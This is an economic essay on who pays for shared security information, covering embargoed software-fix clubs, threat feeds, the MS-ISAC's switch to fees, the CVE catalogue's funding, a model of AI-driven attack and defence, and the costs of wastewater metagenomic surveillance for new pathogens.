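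Another commenter in the discussion with Corbet would go further and publish every flaw immediately, along with a draft fix. That would help people who can patch within hours and end the duplicate reports. But most operators need longer to test a fix, as the PHP case showed, and attackers would read the same announcement. Short embargoes therefore seem easier to defend than no embargo.

### How large should the club be?

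Adding members can spread the cost of fixes, and in Akrites each member also brings engineers. But Akrites points out that every additional organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Secrecy therefore suffers from crowding, as Buchanan's swimming pool does, even though knowledge of the flaw is non-rival.

Suppose each member has a 0.01% chance of leaking a given secret on any day, whether through a careless employee or a break-in. With $n$ members, the chance that the secret lasts $T$ days is

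$$(1-r)^T\,(1-0.0001)^{nT}$$

Athena has about 28 members. The table gives the chance that a secret lasts 30 days in a club of that size and in a club ten times larger.

| Daily chance that an outsider finds the flaw | 28 members | 280 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 43% |
| 2% | 50% | 24% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |

The leak rate is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. A large club gives up a lot of secrecy when outsiders can't find the flaw themselves. The easier the flaw is to find, the less secrecy there is to protect and the less reason there is to keep anyone out. If Corbet is right about how easily flaws are rediscovered, the best club includes almost everyone, and the fix might as well be public.

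Athena limits leaks by letting the size of the club vary by flaw. A member that submits a flaw can keep it private, share it with a trusted subset of members or open it to the whole coalition. Security companies that want to block attacks must describe which software they protect and what kinds of flaw they can stop. Chainguard checks each description by hand and sends each company only the flaws that match.

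Lightwell has expanded its club. In July it limited the Clearinghouse to qualified financial firms and planned to add sectors such as healthcare and telecommunications later. By October any enterprise could subscribe. This spreads the cost over more customers, but a subscription fee is a weaker barrier to attackers than a list of approved firms, since a criminal group could subscribe through a front company. Subscribers to the cheaper Network tier also receive source code. If a fix reaches them before the original project publishes it, a subscriber could work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code.

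### What happens to outsiders

Suppose a fix is ready today, everyone needs ten days to test and install it, and members leak nothing. Attackers can strike as soon as they find the flaw or see the published fix. The table gives the expected number of days on which attackers know about the flaw and an organisation hasn't yet installed the fix.

| | Member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10 | 10 |
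| 10-day embargo, 2% daily rediscovery | 1 | 11 |
| 30-day embargo, 2% daily rediscovery | 1 | 18 |
| 30-day embargo, 10% daily rediscovery | 4 | 31 |
| No club, so the fix comes 90 days later and is published at once, 2% daily rediscovery | 59 | 59 |

If somebody would have made the fix anyway, a 30-day embargo protects members at the expense of outsiders. At 2% a day, each member gains nine days of safety and each outsider loses almost eight. The embargo lowers total risk only if members run at least 46% of the vulnerable systems, weighted by the damage an attack on each would do. At 10% a day, they would have to run at least 78%.

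But if the fix exists so soon because of the club, outsiders gain too. In the example, they are exposed for 18 days with the club and 59 without it. Some evidence supports this more favourable case. Banks had flaws they couldn't fix, and only a small share of the flaws AI has found in open-source code have a patch. Some of the 400 flaws in Java libraries might have gone unrepaired for a long time, although attackers might not have found them soon either.

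Members in the example are just as safe with a 10-day embargo as with a 30-day one, but the extra 20 days leave each outsider exposed for another week. Real members may need longer than 10 days, and maintainers need time to review the fix. A seller should have to justify a long embargo on those grounds, because it also profits from the delay.

Chainguard expected Athena's first disclosures in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats*, but Chainguard's list of updates shows that they began on September 28, 104 days after the launch. If a secret flaw has a 2% chance of becoming known each day, it has a 12% chance of staying secret that long. Some of the 2,000 patches that existed at the launch covered flaws that the projects had already fixed in newer versions, so not all of the flaws were secret then.

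Athena tries to protect outsiders during the wait. Its security partners include Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites and can block a known attack before it reaches them. A small hospital behind one of these services could be protected without even hearing about the flaw. These partners get more detail than ordinary members, which makes sense because each of them can protect many organisations at once. But their filters work only for their own customers, and only against attacks they can recognise in network traffic or on a device. Chainguard says attackers could reach 86% of the flaws over a network, but filters couldn't necessarily block all of those attacks.

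Vendors can also help outsiders by giving subscriptions away. IBM and Red Hat offer Lightwell free to more than 185 American research universities and 100 nonprofits and think tanks. Adding a subscriber to a library of finished fixes costs them very little, so free access removes some of the waste of exclusion. The offer does not help small hospitals and water utilities, which also struggle to pay for security, or organisations outside the United States.

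Outsiders who use software that no longer has an active maintainer have the most to lose. If a club sells its members a private fix and nobody releases a public one, these outsiders stay exposed indefinitely. The private fix may also increase their risk, because each copy gives attackers another chance to work out the flaw. The patch files Athena has promised to publish for older versions would help skilled users, but somebody would still have to build and install the repaired software. Akrites' last-resort service would do more, since it would release a working version for everyone. However, it depends on members continuing to lend engineers to packages that may matter little to their own businesses.

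## Which shared security information will users pay for?

Athena and Lightwell sell a head start on fixes. Companies also buy threat feeds, which give early warning about attackers. A feed lists traces that attackers leave, such as the internet addresses they attack from, the domain names they register and the digital fingerprints of their malicious files. A company that loads the feed into its firewall can block an attacker it has never encountered. The supplier can exclude anyone who hasn't paid, and giving the list to one more customer leaves no less for the others, so a feed is a club good.

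The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so the vendor that fixes a flaw and the company that installs the fix know they are dealing with the same one. If only paying members could look up the numbers, the numbers would be much less useful, even to those members. Some companies pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for a single threat feed, but the CVE catalogue depends on US government funding.

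### How feeds wear out

Attackers change their methods once they learn that defenders have spotted a trace. Changing one byte of a malicious file gives it a new fingerprint, and a new domain name costs a few dollars. AI makes this cheaper still, because a model can rewrite a malicious program for every target. Vendors therefore vet their customers so that attackers can't easily see what defenders have detected, as Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A different cup of TI?*

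This makes a feed partly rival. Suppose attackers would abandon a given internet address after ten days on average anyway, and each subscriber who blocks it adds a 0.1% daily chance that they notice and move on. With $n$ subscribers, the address stays useful for an average of

$$\frac{1}{0.1 + 0.001n}$$

days.

| Subscribers | Days of protection for each | Days of protection in total |
|---|---|---|
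| 10 | 9.1 | 91 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 909 |

If a club grows from 100 to 1,000 subscribers, each existing subscriber loses about four days of protection, but the total across all subscribers nearly doubles. A club that puts its existing members first will probably stay smaller than would be best overall, unless the newcomers' fees make up for the loss.

A list of attackers' server addresses goes out of date quickly, and publishing it speeds this up because attackers can read it too. They then have to replace their servers, though, which takes time and money. Information about attackers' habits, such as how a group moves through a network after breaking in, stays useful longer because habits are harder to change. It is therefore a better candidate for publication.

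### Taking without giving

Many feeds rely on their users for data. A company that has fought off an attack already knows about it, so reporting it doesn't protect the company. Writing the report takes an analyst's time and may reveal an embarrassing break-in.

Suppose 50 companies each see one new attack a month. A report on an attack costs $500 to prepare and is worth $100 to each of the other 49 companies, or $4,900 in total. If everyone receives the reports regardless, no company has a reason to write one. If the group cuts off members who don't contribute, each company can spend $500 a month to receive reports worth $4,900. Because the reports are excludable, the group can require members to contribute information as well as money.

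In 2016, VirusTotal, a Google-owned website that checks suspicious files with dozens of antivirus products, told security companies to add their scanners to the public site or lose access to the results. Some had been using the other products' verdicts without contributing a scanner. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, first required each member to contribute 1,000 new malware samples a day and later switched to a points system. Members can easily meet a volume quota with samples that nobody needs, so the points system also gives credit for useful context.

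The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends threat data free to any organisation that connects, even if it sends nothing back. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in a 2024 audit that the number of threat indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The system also lost more than half of its participants.

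The auditors attributed much of that fall to one major contributor leaving over security concerns, though free-riding could produce a similar fall. They also criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. The system was fragile because so much of its data came from one source, and no other contributor had to fill the gap.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to make sharing threat data less risky for companies. It protects them from certain lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November, first until January 30, 2026, and then until September 30, 2026. Lawyers may advise clients to share less when the protection could disappear. But legal protection alone doesn't get companies to share, since the volume of data shared through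 the government's system fell 93% while the law was fully in force.

### What buyers get from a paid feed

Bouwman and colleagues could compare two leading commercial feeds because one of the researchers interned at an organisation that subscribed to both. The market leaders charged about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and contained about 420,000 traces.

The two feeds barely overlapped. Only 2.5% to 4.0% of the traces appeared in both, even for 22 groups of attackers that both vendors said they were tracking. A trace counted as shared even if the vendors listed it almost a year apart, so a stricter test would have found even less overlap. When both vendors did find a trace, the second found it about a month after the first, on average.

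If the vendors' discoveries were independent, the share of one vendor's traces that the other also found would estimate the other's coverage. By that estimate, each vendor saw less than a tenth of what these groups were doing. The true figure could be higher, because vendors watch different customers and so would see different attacks. Either way, a second feed adds a lot to the first, but buying both could cost as much as $1.3 million a year.

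Low coverage didn't bother the customers much. In 14 interviews, professionals who used paid feeds said they valued a small, well-chosen list because it saved their analysts time. Large free lists contain more traces, but also more false alarms to investigate. Customers are paying partly for the selection, and the analyst hours it saves are a private good.

The interviewees also cared little about price, which is unsurprising because they all worked for organisations that had bought a feed. The sample therefore left out anyone put off by the price. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) compared a broad range of public and commercial feeds and found significant limitations in using them for their intended purposes.

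Free sharing can work well in an emergency. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems already covered 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19, so about three-quarters of the pandemic-related domains were new. The pandemic gave people an unusual reason to volunteer, so the community is weak evidence that unpaid sharing would last.

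### The MS-ISAC starts charging

The best evidence on what ordinary users will pay comes from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), whose feed used to be free. It serves American state and local governments, including schools, public hospitals and water utilities. When one member reports a new kind of attack, the center warns the rest. Members also get round-the-clock monitoring and help after a break-in. Those services take up analysts' time, so membership combines a club good with some private ones.

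The center began in 2003 as an informal network within New York's state government and was receiving federal money by 2005, according to GovTech. Its budget for the 2025 fiscal year was $27 million. In March 2025 the federal government cancelled $8.3 million of that, more than half of what remained for the year, Smart Cities Dive reports. The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) puts the March cut at $10 million. CISA said the center duplicated the agency's own services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources*. The remaining federal funding ended on September 30, 2025.

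The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs the MS-ISAC, spent about $1 million a month to keep it going and introduced fees. The table lists the annual prices from CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*.

| Member | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| Organisation with a budget under $25 million | Up to $1,495; free for the first year in cases of hardship |
| Organisation with a budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
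| State with under 1 million people, covering all its public bodies | $175,000 |
| State with 15 to 25 million people, covering all its public bodies | $850,000 |

According to its *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, the Center for Internet Security gave early buyers 18 months for the price of 12. It also offered a 20% discount.

On the day federal funding ended, the MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including every state. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by June 2026 it had 5,618, or 70% fewer. About half of those had joined individually, including 21 states and roughly 2,700 local bodies. The other 2,895 had joined through the 15 states that paid for everyone within their borders. In *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, Kizzee, a senior vice president at CIS, presents passing 5,000 members as steady growth, which is true only when counting from the introduction of fees.

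CIS also gives a much higher figure, close to 28,000 organisations covered by its statewide memberships. That figure counts organisations that could join at no charge, so it isn't comparable with the peak of about 19,000 actual members when membership was free. If both recent figures describe roughly the same period, only about one in ten eligible organisations had signed up through their state. Making membership free evidently doesn't bring everyone in. Somebody at a small school or library still has to hear about the offer, enrol and read the alerts.

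States gave different reasons for leaving. Washington had a budget deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky reviewed its own security programs and decided that membership wasn't worth the money. Other states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. The membership total doesn't distinguish states that couldn't easily pay from states that didn't want to.

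Federal rules also reduced demand. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security barred states from spending its cybersecurity grants on the MS-ISAC. North Dakota's security chief told StateScoop that he had hoped to buy a statewide membership with that money. In June 2026 the government allowed grants to pay for individual services but not a bundled membership, according to StateScoop (*State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*). CIS later announced that grants could cover membership too (*Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*).

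Some former members may be free-riding, because CIS publishes much of the information for everyone after a delay. Non-members receive cleaned-up intelligence reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories usually within 72 hours. Members are therefore paying partly for a head start, like the one an embargoed fix provides. That head start is worth little to a town that has no one to act on an alert the same day.

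The fall shows that most users wouldn't or couldn't pay for the whole package at these prices and on short notice. It is much weaker evidence of what the package is worth, because a water utility with no money to spare can't pay $1,495 even for a warning that would save it $100,000. In a survey that the Washington Examiner cites, 95% of members said their security would suffer without the center, and 83% said it would be hard to find an alternative. Members didn't have to spend anything to give those answers, which might have helped to save a free service, so the survey probably overstates the package's value, just as the fees understate it.

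The fall also isn't a measure of harm. Measuring harm would require comparing successful attacks on towns that left with those on similar towns that stayed. Even then, a rise among the towns that left could reflect tighter budgets, which would also weaken the rest of their security.

### What the lost members cost everyone else

Losing members could also make a feed worse for those who remain. Suppose attackers work through towns in random order, and each member has a 50% chance of noticing and reporting an attack. If every town belongs, the first report comes after two attacks on average. If only 30% belong, it comes after almost seven.

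The MS-ISAC seems to have avoided most of this damage. In June 2026 it still received data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, only slightly fewer than before, so the members who left must have supplied little of the data. *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), judges the overall effect on the MS-ISAC's intelligence to be minimal because automation has made up for a smaller staff. CIS has an interest in this conclusion because it sells memberships, but the sensor counts support it. The report also says that some federal sources CIS removed or restricted had supplied over 35% of its incoming data, but that less than 2% of the data from those sources was both unique and shareable.

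The main loss is therefore that thousands of towns no longer get warnings that the center still produces and could send them at almost no cost.

The smallest members' fees bring in very little. In June, 1,592 members had budgets under $25 million, and 254 of them paid a reduced fee or none. At $1,495 each, the other 1,338 would bring in at most $2 million a year, or about 7% of the old budget. The center could give every small organisation free alerts and make up the $2 million from states and large counties, as long as it still charged for its analysts' time. MS-ISAC Connect is a step in this direction. The free program lets any eligible organisation attend events and use the center's data, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’*.

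Statewide membership avoids the waste within a state, because the state pays with taxes and no town has to decide whether to buy. By November 2026, 16 states had it. Texas bought coverage through November 2026 for more than 6,000 public bodies, GovTech reports. States have a good reason to buy it, since they bear some of the cost when a town loses its water or a county loses its emergency dispatch. But a warning from a Texas school can also protect a school in Ohio, and Texas has little reason to consider that benefit.

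A Senate bill from Mark Warner would give the center $50 million a year in federal money, almost twice its old budget. CIS is also working with OpenAI on a pilot to strengthen state and local defenses, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). AI could sort alerts for a town that has no analyst, which would make membership more valuable to the organisations least able to use it now.

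### Bono's model of pooled signals

In *The Adversarial Discount*, James Bono argues that pooling information could matter more than buying better defensive AI. In the model, the chance of a break-in is

$$q = \frac{q_0\,h}{q_0\,h + (1-q_0)(1+\delta\, d\, s)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the chance before either side uses AI, and $h$, which starts at 1, measures how much AI strengthens the attack. The defender uses $d$ units of AI, each with effectiveness $\delta$, and can draw on information of breadth $s$. The attacker's AI raises $h$ and also lowers $\delta$, because attackers study the defenses they face and learn to evade them.

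Suppose $q_0$ is 5% and the defender's AI starts with $\delta d s = 4$, which lowers the risk to 1.0%. If the attacker then uses AI that doubles $h$, the risk rises to 2.1%. If that AI also halves $\delta$, the risk reaches 3.4%, undoing more than half of the defender's gain. Spending more on defense also gives the attacker more to undermine, so it can provoke more spending on attack.

A real company has many ways in, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono's main case assumes that the company can process only a fixed amount of information, so ten entry points get a tenth of the attention each. Pooling lets a warning from one help to protect the others. If each point benefits from a share $\gamma$ of the information about every other point, the information available to protect it is

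$$\frac{s}{N}\,[1+\gamma(N-1)]$$

where $N$ is the number of entry points. With no pooling this is $s/N$, and with full pooling it is $s$, however many points there are. The table continues the example with ten entry points, after the attacker has adopted AI.

| Information pooled | Break-in risk at each point | Risk of at least one break-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 57% |
| Half | 4.8% | 39% |
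| All | 3.4% | 29% |

Without pooling, the defense only slightly lowers the risk at each point from the 9.5% it would be with no defensive AI. Half the possible pooling achieves most of the improvement.

Bono compares the two sides by asking how much a unit of the attacker's AI raises the risk relative to how much a unit of the defender's AI lowers it. At the start of the arms race, the ratio is

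$$R_0 = \frac{\alpha N}{\delta_0\, s\,[1+\gamma(N-1)]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial strength of the attacker's AI and $\delta_0$ is the effectiveness of the defender's before any erosion. With full pooling, $N$ cancels out. Bono concludes that pooling completely neutralises the attacker's advantage from having more entry points. That is true of the ratio but not of the company's total risk. With 100 entry points and full pooling, each would still have a 3.4% risk in the example, and the chance of at least one break-in would be 97%.

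The model doesn't prove everything the paper concludes from it.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI strengthens attacks and erodes defenses | Assumption |
| Full pooling removes the number of entry points from the ratio | Proof, given a fixed capacity to process information |
| The arms race settles at a single outcome | Proof, under conditions such as limits on how fast defenses erode |
| Enough pooling pushes attackers toward simpler attacks | Proof, but it assumes that pooling eventually makes complex attacks unprofitable |
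| Companies buy too much private defense | Argument from the diversion of attackers to other targets |
| Companies share too little with one another | Argument from standard public-good theory |

The gap matters most for sharing between companies, where free-riding could occur. The paper doesn't model this. Its formal results concern one organisation with many entry points, which has every reason to pay for connecting its own systems because it keeps the whole benefit. Bono acknowledges that the paper hasn't derived the claim that competing defenders would choose too much private defense and too little sharing. The model also leaves out the cost of pooling, and Bono notes that pooled signals can't stop the initial compromise of a supplier, only what the attacker does afterwards.

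Most pooling of security information between organisations is excludable, although Bono calls it a public good. A security company that protects thousands of customers can combine what it sees on all their networks and sell them the result. Its software collects the data as part of the service, so customers don't have to volunteer anything. This avoids the problem of taking without giving, so pooling among one company's customers may not be badly underprovided.

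Pooling information between security companies is harder, because each wants to keep what its competitors lack. The tiny overlap between the two feeds in Bouwman and colleagues' study suggests that much useful information stays in separate clubs. The Cyber Threat Alliance exists to help security companies share such information, which is some evidence that they can do so without public money. But each company still has good reason to hold back its most valuable findings.

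### The catalogue of flaws

There is no common catalogue of attacker groups, so each security company invents its own names. The same group might appear as Deep Panda in one report and APT19 in another. To compare the two paid feeds, Bouwman and colleagues had to use a list of equivalent names maintained by one security researcher. They could match only about 30% of the traces to a group on that list.

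The CVE program prevents this confusion for software flaws. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs it under a contract with CISA. Hundreds of software companies and projects assign numbers to flaws in their own products, at their own expense. NIST then adds details in the National Vulnerability Database, such as how severe a flaw is and which versions it affects. Security scanners use these numbers and details to identify what a company needs to patch.

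Suppose it costs $50 to describe a flaw properly. Describing 100,000 flaws once would cost $5 million. If 5,000 organisations each researched the 2% of flaws that affected them, they would spend $100,000 each, or $500 million together. These figures are guesses, but doing the work once saves a lot under almost any assumptions. Each organisation's share of the $5 million would be only $1,000, but none of them has to pay it because the entries are free to read.

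In practice the government pays, so the catalogue depends on a single budget. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last minute. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that many experts criticised the program as a "single point of failure". NIST has had problems too, and in 2024 it fell thousands of entries behind in adding details to its database.

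The workload has since grown enormously, partly because of AI. The program had published more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*), and O'Flaherty cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, so companies will pay firms such as VulnCheck to help identify the dangerous ones. These firms can sell that help because the basic CVE numbers remain free for everyone.

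More money would help with the volume of entries but wouldn't automatically improve their quality. Whoever submits a flaw has to do the work of describing it fully, while readers get most of the benefit. Tom Alrich, who works on standards for identifying software, told Starks that a growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable identifier for the affected product. Without one, a scanner can't reliably match the flaw to a company's software, so every reader has to repeat the matching. A strict minimum standard for entries could fix this, but it might make it harder for small open-source projects to report flaws at all.

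CISA says it will keep leading and sustaining the program for the foreseeable future. In September 2026 it published a plan to improve the quality of entries and the program's governance. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck objected that the program could already measure many of the plan's possible indicators of success but doesn't publish the results. NIST asked for ideas on modernising its database in August. In response, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

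Congress could make the arrangement more stable by putting CISA's role in the program into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June on a plan to do this through the annual defense bill. A legal duty would make it harder for an agency to let the contract lapse, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

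Another approach is to find more funders. After the scare in April 2025, members of the CVE program's board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to make the catalogue less dependent on one government. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A second catalogue is a useful backup if the first one fails. But if the two began numbering flaws separately, companies would need a list of which entries described the same flaw.

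## Who pays to watch for new pathogens?

A warning about a new disease is as hard to sell as the catalogue of software flaws, because it is most useful when everyone can read it for free. It is also expensive to produce, since somebody has to keep searching for a pathogen that may not appear for decades. Public health agencies call this work biosurveillance, which means collecting and analysing health data and samples from sewage, travellers or patients to detect outbreaks. Turning the samples into a warning takes several steps.

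| Step | What happens | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Staff collect sewage, swab travellers or take samples from patients | Private good: labour and supplies |
| Sequencing | A machine reads the genetic material in each sample | Private good: each run has limited space |
| Storing the data | The laboratory keeps the results and may share them | Public good if posted, club good if sold |
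| AI analysis | Software flags sequences that are spreading quickly or look engineered | Computing time is private; the software can be a club or public good |
| Confirmation | Experts rule out errors and test more samples | Private good: expert and laboratory time |
| Warning | Someone tells health officials and the public | Public good if published, club good if only subscribers get it |

Pathogen monitoring for a single building is easy to sell. In August 2020, the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in sewage from a dormitory, tested the residents and isolated two students who had no symptoms. The university ran the building, so it kept most of the benefit. A prison or nursing home could buy the same service for the same reason.

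A company can sell a pandemic warning only by withholding it from everyone else. Suppose infections double every five days, and the company warns its subscribers 20 days before it tells anyone else. By the time other people start to respond, the outbreak is 16 times as large, which is bad for the subscribers too. The subscribers get time to stock up on masks, but if masks are scarce, part of what they're paying for is the chance to buy masks that other hospitals then can't get. Publishing the warning immediately would prevent the most illness, but the company would have nothing left to sell.

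### Finding a virus that nobody is looking for

Most wastewater programmes use PCR, a test that copies a chosen stretch of genetic material and therefore finds only the pathogens it was designed to detect. It can miss some strains of even a familiar disease. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) reports that Wisconsin had two unrelated measles cases in February 2026 and that wastewater testing caught one of them. The other patient had a strain that the test didn't detect, according to ASHE, an association of hospital engineers. Officials have since released a modified test.

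Metagenomic sequencing doesn't need a target. It breaks up all the genetic material in a sample and reads the fragments, and software then works out where each fragment, or "read", came from. But sewage contains very little genetic material from human viruses. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites an experiment in which fewer than 0.6% of reads came from viruses, even after the researchers filtered out solids and bacteria. Most of those viruses infect bacteria or plants.

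*Comparing sampling strategies for early detection of stealth* describes two ways software can look for a threat. The first is to examine the sequences themselves. For example, if someone has inserted foreign genes into a known virus, a read that spans the join will match the virus at one end and something else at the other. The second is to track how common each sequence is over time and flag any that increase suspiciously fast. The second method could catch a natural virus unlike any known one, but it is more prone to errors caused by ordinary changes in the sewage.

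AI could help detect viruses that standard software overlooks. Standard methods compare reads with a reference genome, so they may miss a variant that differs a lot from it, as *Contrastive Deep Learning for Variant Detection in Wastewater Genomic Sequencing* (2025) points out. *METAGENE-1* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (the letters of DNA and RNA) from wastewater, much as developers train language models on text. The model recognised reads from human pathogens better than earlier genomic models did, although recognising known pathogens is easier than noticing a new one.

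At the nonprofit SecureBio (2026), AI has already cut the work of expert human reviewers by about 80%. SecureBio gives general-purpose AI models the reads that its software has flagged, access to a database of known sequences and a set of rules for judging the reads. The models settle the clear cases. Without that help, more sequencing would soon overwhelm the reviewers. The network SecureBio belongs to has published 1.3 trillion reads, so a false-alarm rate of one in a billion would have produced 1,300 false alarms.

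### What early detection costs

SecureBio's detection team used to be called the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO). In the cost model of NAO (2024), the system detects a virus once it has read $K$ fragments of it in total. To do that by the time a share $c$ of the population has caught the virus, the number of reads it needs each week is

$$n = (r+\beta)\,\frac{K}{b\,c}$$

Here $r$ is the weekly growth rate of infections, $\beta$ is the weekly rate at which people recover, and $b$ converts the share of people currently infected into the virus's share of all reads. The formula comes from adding up the time everyone has spent infected. New infections each week are $(r+\beta)$ times the number of people currently infected, so the total time spent infected is $c/(r+\beta)$ weeks per person in the population. Multiplying this by $nb$ gives the number of viral reads so far, which has to reach $K$.

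Detecting a virus when a tenth as many people have had it takes ten times as many sequencing reads. But an outbreak grows tenfold in only 3.3 doublings, or about 17 days if infections double every five days, so each extra 17 days of warning multiplies the reads needed by ten.

*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, by Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, estimates the cost by combining sequencing data from four earlier studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. The table gives the estimated annual cost for a single site, with detection at 100 reads. The ranges show how much the estimates vary depending on which study's data is used.

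| Type of virus | To detect it before 1% have been infected | To detect it before 0.01% have been infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus | $52,000 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, using probes | $69,000 to $101,000 | $69,000 to $287,000 |

Norovirus is cheap to detect because it spreads through faeces. The probes in the last row are molecules that pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses. They make detection far cheaper but may miss unknown viruses, and detecting those is the main reason to use metagenomics.

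NAO later put the price of sequencing at under $1,000 per billion pairs of reads, an eighth of what it had assumed two years before. It estimated that flagging a virus that sheds like influenza A before about 2% of people had caught it would typically take three runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines. At roughly 25 billion pairs per run, that would still cost up to $75,000 a week, or $3.9 million a year.

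For an ordinary flu, a warning at 2% would come too late to be much use, because hospitals would already have noticed. The NAO is more worried about a virus like a faster-spreading HIV, which could infect people for years before they fell ill. For a virus like that, a warning at 2% would still be very early. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation of a deployed military population. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks faster than wearable sensors or watching for symptoms, but its lead shrank when a disease spread very fast or when most cases had symptoms. So metagenomics is most valuable against the threats that doctors and patients are least likely to notice, which are also the hardest to sell protection against.

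Results from real sewage are promising so far. The CASPER network, which includes SecureBio and several universities, released data from 1,206 samples taken at 27 American sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). The network once detected measles from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people, and by March 2026 it had detected measles 21 more times. SecureBio cautions that nobody has counted the measles cases the network missed, so these detections don't show how reliable the network is.

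The network's fastest measles warning reached health officials seven days after the sample was taken. SecureBio thinks it could eventually cut this to three days with aggressive investment. If infections double every five days, a warning four days earlier would reach officials when the outbreak was 43% smaller. Gaining the same four days through deeper sequencing would take 74% more reads.

Testing travellers may give earlier warning than testing city sewage. IFP proposes spending $44 million a year to swab arriving passengers at 20 American airports, and estimates that this would detect a new respiratory virus before 0.015% of air travellers had caught it. Testing aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost $10 million and detect a virus before 0.04% of air travellers had caught it. These detection estimates come from simulations and describe infections among travellers rather than the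 whole population.

### Five attempts to sell outbreak detection

Metagenomics has few commercial customers. *Strategies for effective pathogen-agnostic biosurveillance* describes it as mostly confined to academic research and a small clinical market. Companies and nonprofits have tried to sell other kinds of outbreak detection, with mixed results.

| Seller | Buyers | What it sold | What happened |
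|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Governments, hospitals and airlines | Outbreak alerts and forecasts of where a disease will spread | Warned clients about the Wuhan outbreak on December 31, 2019 |
| Biobot | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and local governments | Wastewater testing | Lost its CDC contract to a competitor in 2023 |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | CDC | Sampling and sequencing at airports | CDC expanded the programme, but Ginkgo's wider biosecurity sales collapsed after the pandemic |
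| Metabiota, with the insurer Munich Re and the broker Marsh | Hotels, airlines and other businesses | Insurance against income lost in an outbreak | Almost nobody bought it before COVID-19 |
| ProMED | Readers of its free alerts | Planned subscriptions | Many of its moderators went on strike in 2023 |

BlueDot, a Canadian company, uses AI to scan news and official reports in dozens of languages. ProMED, a free service run by a nonprofit, reported the Wuhan outbreak the day before BlueDot's alert, though that alert is often cited as a triumph for commercial surveillance. Clients had a reason to pay BlueDot even though the first warning was free, because the company also used airline ticket data to predict which cities the virus would reach next. A hospital or an airline can use such a forecast even when the outbreak is public knowledge.

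IFP suggests organising pathogen detection like weather forecasting. The American government pays for weather radar and gives the data away, and private companies sell forecasts based on it. BlueDot fits this pattern, since its product depends on reports that other people publish for free. Its example shows that analysis can sell, but we can infer little from it about who would pay to collect the data.

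Biobot collected data, and its largest customer was the government. In September 2023 the CDC gave the work to Verily, a health company owned by Google's parent, in a contract worth $38 million over up to five years. Biobot said the decision had nothing to do with its past performance, according to WSWS (2023), a socialist news site. A business with one main customer can lose most of its income for reasons it can't control. The public can lose out too, because changing contractors interrupts the data.

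Ginkgo's airport work also depends on CDC. The company and its partners swab volunteers arriving on international flights and test wastewater from aircraft. During the pandemic, Ginkgo sold COVID-19 testing, largely for schools. Its biosecurity revenue fell from about $334 million in 2022 to $53 million in 2024 as that testing ended. Schools, or governments on their behalf, had paid to find infections among pupils, but few customers wanted to keep paying to look for the next disease.

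Free-riding can't explain why Metabiota's insurance failed, because a payout is a private good, and a hotel that doesn't buy a policy gets nothing. Before 2020 most businesses probably thought a pandemic was too unlikely to justify the premium. The organisers of the Wimbledon tennis championships, however, had for years bought insurance that covered pandemics, and reportedly received more than £100 million when they cancelled the 2020 tournament. If more businesses had bought cover, insurers would have had a large financial stake in early detection and might have paid for some of it.

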